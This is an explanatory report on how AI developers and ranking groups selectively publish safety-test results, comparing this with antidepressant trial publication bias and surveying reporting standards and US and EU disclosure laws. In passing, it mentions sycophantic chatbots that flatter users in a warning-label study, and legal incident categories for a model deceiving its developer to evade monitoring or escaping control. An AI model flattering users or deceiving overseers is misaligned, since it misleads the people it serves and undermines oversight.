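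This link can work in the public's favour. According to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, newspapers mentioned a treatment's harms, absolute numbers and a study's limitations more often when the press release did. The other five chatbots' scores might similarly have reached more of the ADL's readers if it had added a sentence listing them. But journalists don't always follow the source's emphasis. The headlines about Grok showed this, though the last name in a ranking is easier to find than the weak point in a medical paper.

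### Warnings about AI

Studies of AI users have mostly examined warnings and labels rather than benchmark scores, at least among recent work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the largest of those described here, with 2,610 participants. Each of them discussed a real dispute or other personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions:

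- no label
- a label saying only that the user was talking to an AI
- a label warning that the AI was sycophantic
- a label that also described the effect this could have on the user.

The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The largest effect was on moral trust, which fell by 0.18 standard deviations among people who saw the simpler warning. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw that warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of those who saw no label did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations.

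The warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but left them about as likely to be swayed by its advice. A researcher who asks only whether a safety rating changes trust could therefore greatly overestimate how much it changes behaviour.

A ranking might have more practical effect than a warning because it shows people an alternative. Someone who learns that one product scored 80 and another 21 can switch, whereas the participants had only one chatbot to use. But the participants saw the warning during the conversation, and most people will read a safety ranking, if at all, long before they next ask a chatbot for advice.

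*Safety Nudges* (2026) also puts warnings next to the conversation, using a browser extension that checks chatbot replies for possible risks. Participants used chatbots for a week without visible warnings and then a week with them, and answered questions about trust and concern after each week. This is a reasonable way to study a tool, but any change could partly reflect news events or a second week of practice. The design also can't show what people would conclude from a model report that omits a risk.

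*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that rate AI systems and the bodies that might certify them. Many interviewees liked the idea of a central certifying authority. One distinguished "trust in AI in general" from trust in a label about one model's performance, and the researchers counted 20 remarks expressing scepticism about AI as a whole. So a good rating may raise someone's trust in the rated model without changing their opinion of AI. The interviews don't show how often people make this distinction when reading a headline.

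None of these three studies measured how many chatbot users know that safety ratings such as the ADL's exist. If few do, the ratings may reach the public mostly through journalists, schools and companies that buy AI products.

### Three ways to be wrong about a ranking

A headline that praises the best model could lead readers to overrate that model, AI models in general, or a model the headline doesn't mention. These errors need separate evidence because they lead to different bad decisions. Someone who overrates the best model may use it for something it does badly, someone who overrates AI in general may see no need for regulation, and a parent who overrates an unmentioned model may leave a child with one of the worst chatbots.

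The ADL's scores show how large the errors could be. The press release gave only Claude's score, 80, and a reader who took it as typical of all six chatbots would overestimate their average by 32 points. Readers who avoided that mistake would still have to guess the other five scores, and might assume 50 for each, or 40 if they supposed the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 80.

| Chatbot | Actual score | Error if the reader guesses 50 | Error if the reader guesses 40 |
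|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57 | −7 | −17 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Gemini | 49 | +1 | −9 |
| Llama | 31 | +19 | +9 |
| Grok | 21 | +29 | +19 |
| Average of the five | 41.6 | +8.4 | −1.6 |

The reader who guesses 40 is almost exactly right about the five chatbots as a group, but overrates Grok by 19 points and underrates ChatGPT by 17. Readers could not avoid these errors from the press release alone, because it contained nothing to distinguish one unmentioned chatbot from another. In this situation, leaving out the scores helps the worst products at the expense of the better ones, even when readers are quite sceptical on average.

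The evidence is strongest that people overrate something when its quality isn't mentioned. Students did this in both laboratory experiments, and employers and cinema audiences seem to have done it when making real decisions. These results apply most directly to a developer that withholds its own model's bad safety score, because the developer, like the sender in the experiments, knows the result and benefits if readers guess high. They apply less directly to the ADL's press release. xAI didn't choose to leave out Grok's score, so readers had no reason to treat the omission as a sign that xAI was hiding something. Readers who overrated Grok would be mistaken more because they lacked information than because they were naive about motives.

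Moderate evidence suggests that readers overrate the winner. The trial with cancer researchers found that a favourable summary raises people's opinion of the product it describes. But the slanted summaries made results look better than they were, whereas Claude's score of 80 was accurate. With an accurate score, readers are more likely to assume it covers more than it does, for example that a chatbot that scores well on antisemitism must also be safe on self-harm. None of the studies here tested whether they do.

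There is only weak evidence that readers overrate AI in general. In Chen and Jin's experiment, receivers raised their estimate of a silent sender's number when public information was favourable, so good news about one model might improve the reputation of others if readers think their safety is related. But the public information in that experiment was about the silent sender's own number, not a competitor's. Readers could also conclude from Claude's success that its rivals must be worse. The ADL may have encouraged this conclusion by writing that Claude "outperforms peers".

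### How to test the best model against the worst

None of the experiments above varied whether readers learned about the best model or the worst. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), by Boutron and colleagues, used a suitable design to examine how slanted news about drug studies affected how patients and caregivers judged a treatment's benefit.

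For AI, researchers could write four short press releases about the same six chatbots, using invented names so that participants don't rely on what they have heard about Grok or ChatGPT:

- One praises the best chatbot and gives only its score.
- One criticises the worst chatbot and gives only its score.
- One gives all six scores.
- One reports only that the chatbots varied.

Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and estimate the score of every chatbot. The researchers know the right answers, so they can calculate each error directly:

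error = reader's estimate − actual score

The researchers could pay participants for accurate estimates, as Farina and Leccese did when they asked people about their beliefs. Comparing the estimates for the unmentioned chatbots with their actual results would show whether readers overrate them. To find out whether readers overrate the winner, the researchers would ask participants how it did on a different safety test, whose result the researchers know but haven't revealed. To measure the effect on views of AI in general, they would ask participants to estimate the average result for all six chatbots and to say how much they trust chatbots as a whole.

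Asking participants about trust wouldn't be enough, since the sycophancy warnings did little to change the chatbot's influence. Participants should also choose a chatbot to use for a task in the experiment, and each release should link to the full table. Counting clicks on that link would directly show how many people look up the missing scores.

About 400 people per version, or 1,600 in total, would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. To detect an effect as small as the 0.11 found for performance trust in the warning-label experiment, they would need about 1,300 per version, or 5,200 in total. They should preregister the questions and the analysis, because the study would lose credibility if it measured several errors and reported only the largest.

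A second experiment could use a developer's model report with three good safety scores and one bad one. Some participants would see only the good scores, some would see those plus a line reading "tested, result not published", and some would see all four. Farina and Leccese's results suggest that the extra line might do little to improve readers' estimates, since their receivers saw an explicit blank and still guessed close to the average. But a journalist or buyer who saw the line would at least know which score to ask for.

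## What would a complete report of results contain?

Medical researchers have compared the published results of drug trials with a nearly complete record of the trials that companies ran. They measured the damage from selective publication and found some evidence that public registration of trials reduces it. AI tests are much easier to repeat in private than drug trials, so a complete report on a model needs some items that a drug trial report doesn't.

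### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. It must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, along with the exact methods it will use to collect and analyse the data. This is called trial registration, and it is the medical form of preregistration. The company must later report the results of the registered methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse again.

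In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for an article on each of 74 trials in the FDA's records. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and involved 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
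|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found 48 positive trials, or 94%. The FDA had judged only 51% of the trials positive.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. The effect size, here the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations, was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's records and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 increase came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from how articles reported the published ones.

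In each of the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's conclusions, the drug had failed on the main measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left out that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Nor is the problem confined to antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples in 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments.

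Averaging several trials together can also hide the result of a single trial. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examined the same 74 trials and found 23 that had appeared only in articles combining several trials. Readers could find the separate result on the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo, for only 22% of these trials. An AI developer that gives one "safety score" for several benchmarks creates the same problem.

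### Did registration help?

A register does little for the public if only the regulator consults it. The FDA's register already gave the agency a full record at the time, but doctors read journals. For the eight older drugs, even Turner and colleagues had to rely on copies of FDA reviews that other colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

New rules in 2005 required researchers to register clinical trials publicly, and a 2007 US law required results to be reported. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) then repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the follow-up gives the share of negative trials accurately reported as 11%, although the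 original figures, 3 of 36, give 8%.

The increase in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The percentage increase fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect to begin with.

The follow-up lists 15 negative trials. All eight with a public registry number were published in a journal, although two were reported there as positive. Only one of the seven without a number was published. Registration probably helped, but we can't tell by how much from a before-and-after comparison of 16 drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the decisions of one drug's makers could explain most of the pattern. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and other things changed between the two periods.

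The wording of a published article can hide a bad result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* counted 52 negative or questionable trials of older and newer antidepressants. Only 25 were published in a journal. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had a summary concluding that the drug worked. A doctor who read only the summaries could therefore have recognised just 10 of the 52 trials as negative.

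### Why AI tests are harder to register

An AI developer can follow the rules of preregistration and still leave out its model's weaker results. It can try ten safety benchmarks over a weekend, register the three on which its model did best, run those three again and publish every registered result. Readers would know nothing about the other seven. A drug company can't easily run ten trials in secret and register the three that went well, because each trial needs doctors, months of work and often hundreds of patients.

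Turner and colleagues could identify the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them. Outsiders have no such list for AI tests, since usually only the developer has a complete record of its private ones. A developer can also retrain a model or change its filters the day after testing it, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

AI benchmark results are in some ways easier to record and check than drug trial results. Testing software can automatically log every run with its time and settings. Outsiders can also repeat a benchmark far more cheaply than a drug trial, if they can use the same model version and prompts.

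Preregistration of AI tests would work best if someone other than the developer held the questions. The developer would name the models, tests and headline measure before seeing any prompts, and the outside tester would count every submission. Arena already handles every private variant tested on its leaderboard, so it could publish such a count, though its rules don't require one.

Few developers or researchers seem to preregister AI tests. In the Evaluation Cards database, the preregistration field was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues designed the cards for published material, and left pilot runs and commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. A developer could therefore discard ten pilot runs and still fill in every field on a card.

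### What the existing standards cover

Four sets of guidance deal with different parts of the problem:

- STREAM is a 28-item checklist by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It applies to benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.
- Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, cover the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and what access they had.
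- Evaluation Cards bring published results from many sources into one database. For details of individual tests they use the data format described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which has fields for who ran the test, the model, its settings, how the tester calculated the score and, where available, the individual replies.
- An international network of government AI institutes offers general advice in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

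All four concern reporting, so a developer can score well on any of them by fully describing a poor test.

#### Versions, settings and comparisons

Under STREAM, a developer names the exact version it tested, lists the safeguards that were active and reports results under alternative conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of why alternative conditions matter. OpenAI tested o1 and its successor o3 on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

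Anyone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the new model knew no more about this dangerous subject than the old one. OpenAI didn't necessarily choose the easier format to give that impression, since SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report. But readers are much less likely to make this mistake when a developer reports both formats.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the setting. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and it looked somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is inexact for one test because the experts took a harder version.

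#### Runs and margins of error

McCaslin and colleagues ask for representative figures such as the mean and the maximum, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

The AAIMES Network recommends reporting margins of error for almost all tests and shows how large they can be. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% range of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

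STREAM also says developers should state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that condition in advance. If a company decides beforehand that a score above 60% means the model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, it will find it harder to explain away a score of 65%.

#### Who ran the test

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine subjects, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the test (1.30) and lowest on how the developer or tester had chosen and paid the people who ran it (0.15). No report gave a full account of that subject or of what access the testers had, such as whether they could switch off the safeguards. Seventeen had no information on the first and 13 had none on the second.

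These details are relevant to selective publication because a tester who depends on the developer for the next contract may hesitate to publish a bad result, and one who could test the model only with its protections on can't report what happens without them.

#### Whether anyone else got the same result

A second source is one of the few protections against a flattering score, but in the June 2026 audit of Evaluation Cards, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one source. In 51.9% of the groups with several sources, scores differed by more than 5%.

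The live version of the database, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure, up from 50,461. It reports 21% divergence between parties. Scores also diverged between test setups in 475 of 2,761 groups, or 17%. The drop from 51.9% to 21% doesn't necessarily mean that testers now agree more often, because the database contains many new results and the site doesn't give the number of groups behind the 21%.

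Some of the disagreement is also due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. Suppose two groups each put the same 200 questions to a model that has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, their scores will differ by more than that about one time in five, even if neither group makes a mistake.

Missing settings make it hard to tell whether a difference between scores is real or due to chance. On the live site, 78% of results lack at least one detail that another tester would need, most often the maximum reply length. The June audit put the figure at 96.5%, though its counting method may have differed. That audit also compared 180 pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. On average, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none, though automated collection may have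 missed settings published elsewhere.

#### What to keep back

The AAIMES Network favors maximum openness by default, except for dangerous test questions, attack methods and questions that developers might train on. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which needs to know what went wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body and include a statement from that body in its report, so that readers know someone outside the company has seen the withheld details.

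#### How three reports measured up

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, compared it with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two analysts usually judged each test separately, and the companies could comment on the results.

At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. Quality also varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one biology test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. No company stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

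These reports are well over a year old and predate STREAM, so they are a poor guide to current practice. But they show that most of the checklist is achievable, since rival companies had already published two-thirds of the items at least in part.

#### The missing list

STREAM and the network's guidance would help readers interpret a published result, but neither has an item for tests that a developer ran but didn't report. The Evaluation Cards database can't fill this gap, because it contains only published results. The project's pre-launch checklist for developers has a similar gap. Evaluation Cards recommends that each headline claim come with settings, a dated source and a route to independent testing, and that developers include at least some safety results. A company could follow all of these recommendations by publishing three flattering claims and a mild safety test, while leaving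 out its other results.

### A short specification

The list below combines the most useful items from these standards with the record of omissions that they lack.

| Item | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Models | Every version and variant tested, with its exact name, and which one the public can use |
| Tests | Every benchmark run on those models since a stated date, including unfinished runs, with who ran it and who paid |
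| Variants and attempts | How many variants, runs and attempts lie behind each figure, and whether the figure is an average or the best |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, method of grading, and whether safeguards were on or off |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for each figure, and a note if there was only one run |
| Exclusions | Every result left out, the reason, and whether the decision came before or after the score |
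| Summary | The best result, the worst result and the spread between them, all for the model the public can use |

The list of tests and exclusions would let readers check for missing results, as the FDA's list of trials let Turner and colleagues identify unpublished antidepressant trials. The summary is for readers who won't open the full table.

For sensitive results, the developer would still list the test and explain why it withheld the score, and an outside body would confirm the details. An entry such as "chemical weapons test, three runs, results seen by a government institute" gives an attacker very little useful information.

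A group that ranks other companies' products, such as the ADL, can use the same summary in its press release.

### One model, twelve results

Suppose a developer builds three variants of a chatbot, tests each once on four 400-prompt safety benchmarks, and releases variant B. The figures are the share of replies that failed, with safeguards on in every column except the last.

| Test | Variant A | Variant B (released) | 95% range for B | Variant C | B without safeguards |
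|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1% | 2% | 1.0–3.9% | 1.5% | 58% |
| Self-harm | 6% | 3% | 1.7–5.2% | 8% | 9% |
| Extremism | 5% | 9% | 6.6–12.2% | 4% | 22% |
| Bias | 12% | 14% | 10.9–17.7% | 11% | 14% |

The developer could drop the bias test and report the lowest failure rate from any variant on each of the other tests. Those rates are 1%, 3% and 4%, so it could advertise an average failure rate of 2.7% without making up any numbers.

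Variant B's average failure rate is 4.7% on the same three tests and 7% with the bias test included. Picking a different variant for each test lowered the reported failure rate by 2 percentage points, and dropping the bias test lowered it by another 2.3.

The developer may have a reason for dropping the bias test. Suppose it checked the prompts after seeing the score and found that 20 of the 400 were faulty, and that 12 of B's 56 failures came from those 20. Without them, B failed on 44 of 380 prompts, or 11.6%, which is still its worst result. Readers can work this out only if the developer reports both the test and the faulty prompts.

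A summary that follows the specification might read:

> The released model did best on weapons prompts, failing on 2%, and worst on bias prompts, failing on 14%. Without safeguards, it failed on 58% of weapons prompts. The developer tested three variants once each on four benchmarks and withheld no results. After seeing the scores, the developer judged 20 bias prompts faulty. Excluding them would lower the bias failure rate to 11.6%.

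This takes four sentences. It omits the 7% average because an average counts a harmful reply about weapons and a biased reply as equivalent, and they aren't. In the full table, the ranges for weapons and self-harm overlap, so the data don't clearly show that B handles one better than the other.

The table also shows that both unreleased variants did better than B on extremism. The developer may have had a good reason to choose B, such as fewer refusals of harmless requests, but it would now have to explain that choice. This is probably part of why companies are reluctant to publish tables like this.

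### Cost, length and gaming

A full record takes work, and developers often release models in a hurry. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that existing model documentation takes too long to produce, and propose a short card instead (EvalCards are separate from Evaluation Cards). But most of the information in the specification already exists in the developer's logs. Reuel and colleagues use converters that turn the output of common testing programs into standard records, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Dhar and colleagues also point out that a team able to train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford to run a standard set of tests.

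Repeating tests to narrow the margin of error costs money, especially with AI agents that work for hours. A small university group can't be expected to run everything five times, but it can still say that it ran each test only once. Developers also test models constantly during training, and a list of every check would be useless. Limiting the list to variants that the company seriously considered releasing would keep it manageable, though the company would have some discretion over which variants count.

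Length is already a problem in model reports. Dhar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4o as an example of a document too long and complex for many of the people who need it. Putting all the additional detail in the same document would make this worse.

A short card can leave out too much detail. In the sample card that Dhar and colleagues made for OLMo 2, an openly available model, the safety section consists of one score, 80.6, for six datasets combined. A reader can't tell whether the model did badly on one of the six, just as doctors couldn't find the failed trials inside pooled articles.

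The better solution is to keep the full record in a database and show readers a short summary first. Evaluation Cards present the same data in a plain-language view for policy readers and a detailed view for researchers. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed called the time saved "huge", but the project hasn't yet systematically tested how well readers understand the cards.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers could game a reporting requirement. A developer could leave an embarrassing run off the list by calling it debugging, or add a dozen easy tests so that nobody notices the bad one. Dhar and colleagues use the term "compliance washing" for satisfying a rule with incomplete or flattering disclosures, and the AAIMES Network warns that very rigid formats may encourage gaming. In medicine, public registration has not fully prevented misleading reports. The two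 newer antidepressant trials that were presented as positive in print both had public registry numbers.

The required summary keeps developers from using easy tests to hide a bad result. If the developer in the example added six benchmarks on which variant B never failed, the variant's average failure rate would fall from 7% to 2.8%, but the developer would still have to print its worst result, 14%, at the top.

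Someone outside the company needs to check for hidden runs. An auditor could compare the published list with the developer's logs and computing records, or an independent tester could hold the questions and count the submissions. The developer could also sign a statement that the list is complete. Leaving out a bad result, which today is only an omission, would then make the signed statement false, and an employee who knew about the missing run could prove it. Whether the company would face a penalty depends on the law.

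## Do laws or contracts require weak results to be published?

Laws and contracts mostly do not require developers to publish weak results. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks. Under European Union rules, the regulator receives much more detail than the public does. None of these rules requires a developer to publish every safety score. Contracts with outside evaluators can give the developer a say in what those evaluators publish.

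### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

When such a company releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include these in its ordinary model report. But the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves developers a lot of room to be selective.

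Much of that room comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. The model must be capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes bias, antisemitism and bad advice to a suicidal teenager.

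Developers also write their own "frontier AI framework", a public document describing how they will assess and manage these risks. The summaries cover only assessments made under that framework. The law doesn't define "summary" or require one to include scores, margins of error or the number of variants tested.

Suppose the developer in the last section's worked example is large enough for the law to apply, and its weapons test covers chemical and biological weapons and is part of its framework. It would have to summarise the test result, but not necessarily publish the 2% failure rate or the 58% rate without safeguards. It could leave out the self-harm, extremism and bias tests, including the released variant's worst result of 14%. It would also have no duty to publish anything about the two variants it never released.

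Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a bad test result doesn't usually count as one. Most types of incident involve actual harm. One type is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The public gets no report on a model that stays inside the company. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators had considered requiring public disclosure of these assessments, but late amendments removed them from the disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

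### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers will therefore often know about a redaction, but not about a result that the developer never put in the summary.

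SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announced "our model gives no useful help with weapons" while withholding the 58% figure might break this rule, even if the claim was true with safeguards on. Legislators added a late exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The same late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers.

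A company may worry more about being exposed by an employee than about the fine. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. They could therefore report a required summary that they knew was misleading, but if they knew only that the company had withheld a poor bias score, they would have no violation of SB 53 to report.

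### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish the same kinds of summaries that California requires and may redact them on the same grounds. They will also send confidential summaries about internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

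The final law is weaker than earlier versions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

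The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the new office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The office could ask for a list of tests or actual scores, which might reveal weak results, but it doesn't have to.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later.

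The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help outsiders compare them. The developer hires and pays an auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published, and is therefore the outsider most likely to notice when a summary omits a bad result.

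The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. An auditor could object if the company left a required weapons assessment out of its summary, but couldn't make the company publish a bias score that the law doesn't cover. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, so even they may not see everything the auditor saw.

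### Europe's regulator sees more than its public

Article 53 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public has no general right to it. Developers must, however, publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs to this category. Developers of these models must test for and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply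 with the Act another way.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model. The report must include test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more samples. Random selection prevents a developer from picking its most flattering replies, though the developer still has some discretion over which evaluations are relevant.

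Under the same code, developers publish a shortened report with a high-level description of the results, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Disclosure rules in both Europe and California are weak for models used inside a company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that signatories to the European code must describe how they use a model, including in developing other models. But neither the code nor California's SB 53, they find, specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public.

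| Rules | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk results at release | Confidential summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | Confidential summaries on internal use and the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
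| EU AI Act and code | High-level summary from signatories, where necessary | Test results on request, and a detailed report from signatories | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

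### Congress could still change the state laws

As of 2 December, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to stop states from filling the gap. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

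A bill in Congress could have a more direct effect. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a major change on 19 November that would preserve state laws that give more protection than the federal one. She had not yet released the full text.

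Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but what they will do about AI is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a federal law overrode state laws, Illinois's audit requirement would probably be the biggest loss, because neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

### Can a true safety claim be deceptive advertising?

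Laws can require weak results to be published if leaving them out would create a false impression. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, said in its 1983 policy statement on deception that an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The FTC presumes that health and safety claims matter. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers information that is factually correct but deceives through its overall presentation.

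Advertising law is more useful against half-truths than against silence. A developer could face legal action if it advertised "our safest model yet" on the strength of three good tests after seeing the model do much worse than its predecessor on a fourth. It would be much harder to bring a case if the developer had published the three scores and made no broader claim, because advertising law generally does not require a company to volunteer every unfavourable fact.

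Regulators have acted against AI companies over misleading performance figures:

- In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the FTC, the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing.
- In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figures in future advertising.

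Workado's case is fairly close to selective publication, since the company used a score from favourable material to make a claim about all material. But both regulators objected to the accuracy of the advertised number. No regulator appears to have brought a public case against a leading chatbot developer over a safety score that was accurate but selectively reported.

### Groups that rank other companies' models

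None of these disclosure duties applies to the ADL, the Future of Life Institute or CCDH, because they don't develop the models they assess. The FTC's power over deceptive advertising generally doesn't extend to genuine non-profits either, and American courts strongly protect public commentary. A company could sue over a false and damaging score, but the ADL's published report included scores for both Claude and Grok, and leaving one out of a press release didn't make the other false.

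However, a developer that quotes such a ranking in its own advertising could face questions from the FTC. If Anthropic advertised Claude as "the safest chatbot" because it came first in the ADL Index, the agency could ask whether a test of antisemitism and extremism supported such a broad claim.

### Who decides what an outside evaluator publishes?

An evaluator that tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account can usually publish without the developer's permission, subject to the terms of service. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The developer will normally ask for a confidentiality agreement and may want to read the report before it is published.

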